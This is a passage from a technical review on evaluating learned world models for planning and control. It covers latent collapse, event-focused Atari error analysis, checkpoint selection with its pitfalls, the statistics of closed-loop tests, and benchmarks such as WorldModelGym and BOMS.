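If errors in the action differences mislead the planner, training that reduces them should improve control. Min and colleagues tested this in 72 training runs, with six training objectives, four tasks and three random seeds. They measured closed-loop success for the standard objective and two of the alternatives, and none of the eight comparisons with the standard objective showed a clear gain or loss. On Reacher, for example, one alternative lowered Q by 8.4 percent relative to the standard objective, but success went from 58.5 to 56.1 percent, which is within the margin of error.

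A planner's faults can hide an improvement in the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates failures caused by the model from those that another planner would avoid with the same model and computing budget. In the PushT training data, neighbouring actions have a correlation of 0.87, but the standard planner samples the five actions of each block independently. It therefore spends much of its search on jerky sequences unlike those the model learned from.

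Lu and colleagues removed this complication by having each model choose from a fixed set of 128 sequences, all of which they also ran in the simulator. Further training reduced prediction error by 23 percent for both DINO-WM on PushT and LeWorldModel on Cube. This closed half the gap between the model's choices and the choices the real outcomes would have produced on PushT, but it did not improve the choices on Cube.

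To explain the difference, they measured how much of the error in the predicted costs could affect a choice. Adding the same amount to every cost, or multiplying every cost by the same positive number, doesn't change which sequence has the lowest cost. They therefore applied the adjustment of this kind that best fitted the predicted costs to the true ones, then measured the remaining error. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, reductions in this error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the chosen sequences, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error.

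Averaging the costs from three separately trained copies of a model cancels some of the errors that the copies don't share. On PushT, this raised LeWorldModel's closed-loop success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 percent. Searching three times as many sequences with one copy did not help.

Other studies have found larger gains. *AD-WM* (2026) describes a model trained so that the action can be recovered from the change it predicts in latent state. On difficult starting positions in Cube, the model succeeded 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for a matched LeWorldModel.

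*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) changed the training data instead. Both versions of its model learned PushT from 164 human demonstrations, and one also learned from "branches", in which the simulator returned to a recorded state and ran altered actions. The model receives the true physical state, so the study provides little evidence about learning from images. On held-out demonstrations with the recorded actions, the two versions' predictions were about equally accurate. With random actions, training on branches cut the error in the block's predicted position and angle to less than a third. It also raised the rank correlation between predicted and true costs from 0.49 to 0.80, and the average share of the target that the planner covered with the block from 43.8 to 78.4 percent.

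A test on recorded actions alone would not have shown this improvement. However, the better world model only raised the planner's coverage to the level of a controller that imitated the demonstrations, which covered 78.3 percent. When Pandya replaced the model's costs with exact costs from the simulator, the planner's coverage rose by another 12.2 points.

### Almost no error from a collapsed latent space

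Measuring error in latent space instead of in pixels isn't enough, as a control by Min and colleagues shows. LeWorldModel's training normally includes a term that spreads the latent states over a Gaussian distribution. Without this term, the encoder can make prediction easy by giving different images nearly the same latent state.

Removing this term reduced the latent prediction error by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002. Closed-loop success fell on every task:

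| Task | Normal model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these rates come from only 50 trials, but on PushT the difference is far too large to be chance. Choosing the model with the lowest latent error would have meant choosing the collapsed one every time. A model can't improve its latent rollout consistency just by shrinking its latent space, but this metric still needs to be used alongside a probe.

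### Rare events that averages hide

Harmful errors can also be concentrated in a few moments. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) showed this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for the task. The researchers made two noisy versions of a perfect model, adding noise mostly to the relevant numbers in the first and only to the irrelevant ones in the second. The total errors differed by 1 percent, but a planner succeeded 37 percent of the time with the first version and 97 percent with the second.

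Another model, trained on 12,000 random moves that rarely included picking up the key, had small average errors. But at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", when the true value is 1 and the door opens only at 0.5 or above. The door therefore stayed shut in every future the model predicted, and the planner never succeeded.

### Replacing imagined Atari steps with real ones

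In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) looked for such moments in world models of Atari games. They tested three published types of model: IRIS, Simulus and DIAMOND, a diffusion model whose developers stress the importance of visual detail. For each model and game, they made 400 open-loop rollouts of 60 steps and paired each rollout with the real video recorded under the same actions.

A separate network, trained once for each game, reads every pair of consecutive frames and reports whether the player has gained or lost points and whether the episode has ended. From its readings, the researchers calculate the return

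G = Σ γ^(t−1) · sgn(r_t) · (1 if the episode has not ended before step t, otherwise 0)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, sgn keeps only its sign, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The return error is the average absolute difference between the imagined and the real return.

Liu and Tang then replaced some of the imagined frame pairs with real ones and recalculated the return. The detector has no memory, so replacing one pair changes its reading only at that step. If the average error falls from 2.0 to 0.6, the replacement has removed 70 percent of the error. They replaced the pairs at steps where a real reward or ending occurred, along with one step on either side. For comparison, they replaced the same number of pairs chosen at random or by the largest image error.

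The table shows medians over the 44 combinations of model and game that passed their reliability checks.

| Steps replaced | Return error removed | Share of these steps at events |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and endings | 70% | 100% |
| Random | 17% | 16% |
| Worst by MSE | 15% | 19% |
| Worst by SSIM | 11% | 15% |
| Worst by LPIPS | 15% | 16% |

The models predicted images of events about as accurately as images of other steps, with a median pixel-error ratio of 0.85. Using image scores to find harmful errors would therefore have worked no better than choosing steps at random. For DIAMOND on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, replacing an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69 percent of the return error, compared with 86 percent when all 60 were replaced.

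Part of this result follows from the method, because the return depends only on rewards and endings. Any error must come from real events missing from the imagined video or false events in it. In the experiment, missing events were usually the larger problem. In 33 of the 44 cases, restoring the event steps removed at least 20 percentage points more of the error than restoring all the other steps. The reverse was true in five cases, and the difference was smaller than 20 points in the other six.

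The detector could also have caused the result, for example by relying on the score display instead of the action. Hiding the display in Pong and Freeway did not change the result. Using the models' own reward predictors, in the 25 cases where they were reliable on real video, did not change it either.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a simulated environment for language agents. In 456 of 512 recorded runs, the options an agent could click differed from those in the real program. Only 11 of the runs had the wrong final verdict on whether the agent succeeded.

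### Where events did not explain the error

Replacing event steps removed more error than replacing random steps in 39 of the 44 cases. The five exceptions were DIAMOND on Boxing, IRIS on Seaquest, Simulus on Hero, and both IRIS and Simulus on Ms. Pac-Man.

In Boxing, DIAMOND's imagined return was 6.67, while the real return was 2.31. Restoring the real scoring moments removed only 12 percent of the error, and restoring everything else removed 72 percent, so most of the error came from points the detector counted when none had been scored. DIAMOND's own reward predictor gave the opposite result, so this exception may be partly due to the detector.

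For IRIS on Seaquest, restoring the events increased the error by 26 percent. False rewards elsewhere had probably offset the missing ones, so restoring the real rewards made the total too high. In Ms. Pac-Man, the event steps and their neighbours make up 42 percent of the video, so a random selection includes many of them, and the two methods differed by only 3 points.

### Missing or late

Liu and Tang tested whether deterministic models trained on squared error were drawing rewards a few steps too early or too late. On Freeway, the detector found 9.1 percent of the real rewards at the correct step. Allowing an error of up to eight steps raised this only to 15.3 percent. Across five games, at least 76 percent of the shortfall remained with this allowance, so most of the missed rewards were absent or unrecognisable. Timing mattered more for DIAMOND on Freeway, where the same allowance raised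 the share found from 76.7 to 93.2 percent.

The researchers then trained a diffusion model on the same data to see whether it would restore the missing events. They developed a rule on Freeway and recorded it before they knew the results for four other games. The rule was that if the original model showed fewer than half of the rewards at the right step, the diffusion model should reduce the return error by more than a set minimum. It predicted a reduction this large on Pong, Breakout and Seaquest but not on Kangaroo, and all four predictions were correct.

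| Game | Rewards found, original | Rewards found, diffusion | Return error, original | Return error, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9% | 94% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 35% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Breakout | 7% | 23% | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Seaquest | 6% | 36% | 1.35 | 0.57 |

Liu and Tang credit the diffusion model's improvement to its network design, not to its sampling or training loss. Sampling could have helped by producing one sharp future, whereas squared error favours a blur when several futures are possible. To test this, they trained the same network to make a single prediction under squared error. It still had a lower return error than the original model on all five games, and it showed 95 percent of the rewards on Freeway. Longer training doesn't explain the gain either, because the original model had 30,000 updates and the diffusion model only 8,000.

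Restoring events also improved the choice between plans. The researchers ranked eight action sequences from each of 150 game states. In all seven cases with reliable readings, replacing the event steps increased the share of pairs of sequences ranked in the right order, while replacing random steps made almost no difference. On Pong, the diffusion model ordered 61 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for the original model, which is chance level.

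### What the tests require

Min and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, including velocities and contacts between objects, and run hundreds of action sequences from it. As Pandya notes about similar branching, this can't be done on real hardware, because nobody can restore a robot and its surroundings that precisely. The method also needs access to the model's latent states and, to judge the rankings, the true physical state.

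Event substitution needs only frames from the model, so it also works on models whose internal states are hidden. The real videos must come with recorded actions and rewards, and the test covers only those actions. Ranking alternative plans still requires a resettable simulator.

The detector is the main practical obstacle. Liu and Tang required it to reach an F1 score of at least 0.90 on separate recordings, and it fell short in some of the 26 games. F1 accounts for both missed rewards and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The method also suits tasks with rare, visible rewards better than tasks with a continuous reward, such as a pendulum's distance from upright, where no small set of steps determines the return.

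## Choosing a model or a training checkpoint

An engineer choosing a world model usually has many candidates, because training programs save checkpoints at regular intervals and two training runs of the same design can produce quite different models. A common rule is to take the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the error measure used in training, calculated on recordings the model was not trained on.

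### Lower loss, worse landings

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, tested this rule on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly between two flags. They trained world models similar to DreamerV3 on 872 flights by human pilots, including some crashes. They trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint every five. They then used a cross-entropy planner to fly 20 episodes with each checkpoint. A return above 200 counts as a perfect landing and one below −100 as a catastrophe.

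In one training run, the smoothed return rose to 153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Such collapses were common, occurring in five of a group of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

The models in this study receive no images, only eight numbers that include the lander's position, velocity and angle, so neither pixel errors nor missing velocity can explain the collapses. The study therefore separates the problem of choosing a checkpoint from the problems of image scores.

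Validation loss was no better for comparing separate runs:

| Training run | Late validation loss | Return, last ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 777 | 35.98 | +189 |
| Seed 12345 | 34.68 | +158 |
| Seed 12345, altered reward predictor | 32.75 | +124 |

The altered reward predictor uses only part of the latent state, so that run differs in design as well as in loss. Two more runs with seed 12345 used another type of graphics card. The standard design ended with a return of −32 and the altered design with +15, and both runs had lower losses than the run with seed 777. Changing only the graphics card lowered the standard design's final return from +158 to −32, so a single training run is weak evidence about a design.

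Smolyanskiy and Shock also looked for a warning sign that would not require test flights. They calculated 27 measures for every checkpoint, including validation loss and several rollout errors, and summarised each across training by its mean, final value, largest fall and trend, which gave 108 candidates. With so many candidates and only 17 training runs, a few will correlate with the returns by chance. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the returns among the runs many times and recording the best correlation each time.

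None of the 108 candidates passed. The best, the trend in the error of the predicted total reward, had a rank correlation of 0.82, but in 12 new runs its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. A candidate needed a correlation of about 0.76 to 0.88 to pass, so a moderately useful measure would also have failed.

The researchers suggest that such measures may be unable to detect a collapse because the measures all start from recorded flights, while a collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. The models also barely predicted crashes. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but 25 steps ahead the models predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. This was true of the healthy runs too, so it does not explain why others collapsed.

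Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the Reward Observability Fraction worked and proposed using it to select checkpoints. It estimates how much of what determines the predicted reward could show up in the next observations. In one run, its rank correlation with return was −0.71. Across further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and the researchers withdrew the claim. The abstracts of the earlier versions still contain the claim.

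### The same problem with images

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a similar mismatch in models that learn from images. Singh retrained LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task and compared two checkpoints from the retraining with the developers' released checkpoint. Each goal was a position that the agent in the recordings had reached 25 or 100 frames later, and the planner had 50 steps to reach it. A model that predicted that nothing moves would get an error of 1.

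| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goals 25 frames away | Goals 100 frames away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first | 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| Developers' | 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

One-step error ranked the checkpoints correctly for near goals. For far goals, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error would have given a success rate of 20 percent instead of 54 percent. The two more accurate models tended to overshoot, and on average they finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Their accuracy may not be the cause, because they also receive three frames at a time, while the least accurate model receives one.

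The validation loss can also be wrong. LeWorldModel contains batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's activations with averages stored during training. In Singh's runs, the stored averages lagged behind the changing weights, which inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300. The program's "best" checkpoint was simply the one with the most up-to-date averages. Singh detected the fault by comparing the loss on the same data with the layer in training and evaluation modes, and fixed it by recalculating the averages over 100 to 200 batches of training data.

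Offline checks can still catch some failures. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes a rule for screening decoder-free models trained with different amounts of data augmentation (artificial changes to the training examples). A checkpoint passes if its sensitivity for a fixed history is low enough and its latent states still separate the physical states under test. With thresholds set on two or three tasks, the rule identified the checkpoints that planned well on other tasks with a balanced accuracy of 90 percent (the average of its accuracy on good and bad checkpoints). With thresholds set on a single task, balanced accuracy averaged 85.5 percent and was 72.3 percent in the worst case. Setting the thresholds requires tasks with known planning results, so the rule reduces the need for closed-loop tests but does not eliminate it.

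### How many test episodes a comparison needs

Closed-loop tests measure the right thing, but a small number of them gives a very rough answer. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation s, the average over n episodes has a standard error of s/√n. In the LunarLander study s was about 80 to 120, so an average over 20 episodes is uncertain by 18 to 27 points. For two checkpoints tested on separate episodes, the difference has to exceed

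1.96 · √2 · s/√n

to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. That is roughly 50 to 75 points. With s = 100, detecting a true difference of 20 points four times out of five would take about 390 episodes per checkpoint.

Starting both checkpoints from the same states reduces the number of episodes needed, because an unusually hard start affects both. If their returns have a correlation of 0.5 across starting states, half as many episodes are enough.

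When each episode is scored only as a success or failure, the comparison depends on the episodes in which the checkpoints' results differ. Singh's corrected checkpoint reached 47 of 50 near goals, and the developers' checkpoint reached 42 of the same 50. Their results differed in five episodes, and the corrected checkpoint succeeded in all five. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all five with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent, so success rates of 94 and 84 percent do not establish which is better.

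Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to overestimate how good it is, and this bias grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If 100 checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest average score will exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard errors. That is 56 points with 20 episodes per checkpoint and a per-episode standard deviation of s = 100.

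Smolyanskiy and Shock measured this effect on policies trained inside a world model. The best of 20 saved policies had an average return of 217 over the 100 episodes used to choose it, and 190 over 100 new ones. For a policy trained without a world model, also the best of 20, the average return fell from 193 to 184. The world-model policy's lead therefore shrank from 24 points to 6 (95 percent interval −24 to +32). Earlier versions of the paper reported a win for the world model, but the revised version reports a tie.

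Detecting rare failures takes even more episodes. If a controller has no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. With one LunarLander checkpoint, the planner had no catastrophes in the first 20 episodes and three in 100.

More episodes with one checkpoint cannot show how much training runs differ. For a comparison of two designs, an engineer needs several runs of each. If a design has m runs with n episodes each, the standard error of its average return is

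√(s_run²/m + s²/(m·n))

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose s_run is 80 and s is 100. One run with 100 episodes has a standard error of 81 points. Five runs with 20 episodes each have a standard error of 37, for the same number of episodes.

### A selection procedure

These results suggest an order of work in which cheap tests remove bad candidates and closed-loop tests decide among the rest.

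1. State the use before looking at any scores. Yu and colleagues recommend declaring the tasks, the type of controller, the form of the actions and the prediction horizon, because a model can suit one use and fail at another, as Singh's checkpoints did with near and far goals. The engineer should also decide how much rare failures matter. On fresh LunarLander episodes, the policy trained in the world model had 70 perfect landings and 5 catastrophes in 100, and the policy trained without one had 49 and 1. Their average returns were almost the same, so the choice depends on what a crash costs.

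2. Reject gross failures with an image score from open-loop rollouts. This takes little time and finds broken decoders, frozen predictions and mistakes in data preparation. Small differences in the score are no reason to reject a model. For a model without a decoder, latent rollout consistency can take the place of the image score. The test images must also match the training images. Singh first tested planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom that looked nearly the same to a person, and every result was worse than random actions, although a probe on real frames could read the agent's position almost perfectly.

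3. Test the physical quantities the task depends on, with a tracker or with probes. This shows what a model has wrong, such as velocity, and so whether more training or different data might help. Averages for each quantity are not enough. The grid-world model of Wang and colleagues that missed the key pickup had small average errors for every quantity, so the test needs to include the moments when important events occur.

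4. Compare predictions for different actions from the same state, using the tests with a resettable simulator. A model that predicts the results of recorded actions well may still be wrong about the alternatives.

5. Spend a small closed-loop budget on candidates from several training seeds. Only this step exposes a model to the states its own controller reaches. A few episodes per candidate are enough to remove those that have collapsed, and the remaining episodes can go to the best few. All candidates should face the same starting states.

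6. Confirm the winner on fresh episodes. The score that led to its selection is biased upwards, so the result to report is the new one.

Min and colleagues ran a confirmation of this kind when they compared training objectives. They tested every model on the same 256 episodes per task and averaged results over three training runs before comparing objectives. Because they made eight comparisons, they used 99.375 percent intervals instead of 95 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less.

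None of these studies compared the whole procedure with spending the same effort on closed-loop episodes, so the thresholds in the offline steps should be lenient. A strict threshold could discard a good model, such as Schmidt and colleagues' copy of LeWorldModel that planned well despite a latent rollout consistency of 0.

If several finalists are about equally good, combining them may help more than choosing one. Lu and colleagues trained three copies of each model with different seeds and compared strategies by how much of the gap to perfect predictions each closed when the planner chose among fixed action sequences. Choosing the best copy on separate development data gained a median of 0.3 percentage points over using a single copy, and was better in only 10 of 18 cases. Averaging the three copies' standardised costs gained 2.2 points and was better in 16 cases. A copy trained three times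 as long did worse than an ordinary copy in 12 cases. Averaging triples the computation needed during planning, and all of these gains are small.

### Which test decides for which use

| Use | Tests that decide | Role of image scores |
|---|---|---|
| Video for viewers | Ratings by people, and FVD on equal numbers of videos | A main measure |
| Policy evaluation | Agreement between success in the model and real success, for weak and strong policies | Reject gross failures |
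| Planning | Choice among actions from the same state, then closed-loop return | Reject gross failures, and more important if the planner compares pictures |
| Scientific simulation | Physical quantities over long rollouts, conserved quantities, and conditions outside the training data | Supporting evidence |

The recommendations for viewers, policy evaluation and planning largely follow Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also advise against adding image scores to the other results in a single total, because high image scores could then offset wrong responses to actions. If a ranking needs one number, they propose pass-or-fail gates, where a model that fails on its response to actions, its predicted outcomes or its evaluation of policies gets zero, whatever its other scores.

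For policies trained inside a model, Yu and colleagues also recommend subtracting the return the finished policy actually earns from the return the model predicts for it. A large positive difference means training has found actions that work only because of the model's errors. Testing a fixed set of policies can miss this, because those policies may never reach the states where the model is wrong.

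Scientific simulation has the strictest requirements, because a user may want to know the motion itself and has no controller to correct errors. When the true states are available and the system conserves energy, SyMetric can help choose among models, as it did during the development of HGN++.

### What WorldModelGym offers

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark whose public leaderboard opened on 28 July 2026, provides a ready-made test of choices between actions. Reka, an AI company, ran five action sequences from the same state in the real environment and recorded the total reward of each. Four are similar variations and one is random. The world model receives eight earlier frames and predicts the rewards of all five sequences, and the benchmark selects the sequence with the highest predicted total. The score is

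normalized regret = (best return − return of the selected sequence) / (best return − return of the random sequence)

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points, with the random one earning 33. A model that leads us to choose the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Choosing blindly among the five would give an average regret of 0.58, so a regret well below 1 is not evidence of a good model on its own.

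A model can also make the right choice by luck. The benchmark therefore reports the error of the predicted rewards as well.

WorldModelGym has more than 100 test environments, including Atari games, robot manipulation and simple control tasks. It accepts models with any kind of internal state as long as they predict rewards. It can replace a home-made test in step 4 if one of its environments resembles the intended use. Step 5 is still needed, because the benchmark fixes the action sequences in advance and no controller reacts to what happens. Reka lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of any check on how realistic the images look.

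An earlier version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* was closer to a closed-loop test. A trained policy acted in the real environment but saw only the frames predicted by the world model, and the score was the share of its normal return that the policy kept. That version also accepted video models that do not predict rewards. Its scores are not comparable with the later version's because they measure something other than normalized regret.

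### When closed-loop tests are costly or unsafe

Yang, Hung and colleagues found in *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) that a few real trials can be far more useful than validation loss for choosing a model. They used simulated robots and models that receive physical states. Each task had 150 candidate models, and a policy could be trained inside any of them. On one data set for a two-legged walker, the model with the lowest validation loss led to a policy with a return of 39, while the best candidate led to one with a return of 4,002. Choosing by validation loss worked much better on a similar data set for HalfCheetah, where it led to a return of 5,978, compared with 6,607 for the best candidate.

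Their method, BOMS, chooses which candidates to test:

1. It picks a first model at random, trains a policy in it and measures the policy's return over a few real episodes.
2. It compares the model's predictions with those of every other candidate, for the same states and actions. Models with similar predictions probably lead to similar returns.
3. From the returns so far, it estimates the return of each candidate and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then tests the candidate with the best combination of high estimate and high uncertainty.
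4. After a fixed number of rounds, it selects the model with the highest measured return.

The researchers scored the final choice from 0 (the best candidate) to 100 (a return of zero). The comparison includes off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recordings alone. They averaged the results over nine data sets of simulated walking, hopping and running.

| Selection method | Average regret |
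|---|---|
| Validation loss | 46.5 |
| Off-policy evaluation | 42.2 |
| BOMS, 5 rounds | 27.7 |
| BOMS, 20 rounds | 15.7 |

Five rounds took 25 episodes, with at most 2.5 percent as many steps as the training data. BOMS beat both alternatives on 8 of the 13 data sets after five rounds and on 11 after twenty. Four of the 13 were for robot hands and arms. Its worst failure was on another walker data set, where its regret after 20 rounds was 74, compared with 19 for off-policy evaluation. Because BOMS selects the model with the highest measured return, that model's return also needs to be confirmed on new episodes.

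Any published comparison should state the budget for testing policies in the real environment. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reports that the training method that looks best can change with the number of policies researchers may test. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore proposes a fixed number of test episodes, which a selection algorithm distributes among the candidate policies.

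Evaluations on real robots typically use 10 to 50 trials per policy, so stopping at the right time matters. An engineer who runs an ordinary significance test after every trial and stops at the first positive result will get too many false positives. Sequential tests account for repeated checking. The test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needed up to 32 percent fewer trials to compare two policies than earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded measures of progress, which provide more information per trial than success or failure. These methods work equally well for comparing two world models used by the same planner.

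With more than two candidates, most trials should go to those that are hard to tell apart. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method that allocates trials this way and limits the probability of a wrong ranking no matter when the engineer stops testing. The method needed up to 50 percent fewer hardware trials than comparable methods. It can also use results from a simulator or a video world model to decide which real trials to run first.

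A video world model can sometimes replace the real robot in tests. *WorldGym* reports that the success rates of several robot policies in its model correlated strongly with their real success rates. But the model must already have passed such a comparison, so a new candidate cannot be used to validate itself. If two candidates share training data, they may also share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

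None of these methods makes a trial safe. Yang and colleagues note that BOMS may test dangerous policies, and suggest combining it with limits on the allowed actions, rules for ending an episode early, or a cautious backup controller. An engineer can also run every candidate in a conventional simulator first and use the real machine only for those that pass.

When real trials are impossible, Yu and colleagues suggest approximating tests of alternative actions, for example with a simulated reconstruction of the real scene or with pairs of recorded segments that begin in similar states and continue with different actions. These approximations can expose a model that responds wrongly to actions, but they cannot rule out a collapse like those in LunarLander. A model chosen this way is therefore better suited to advising an existing controller than to replacing it.
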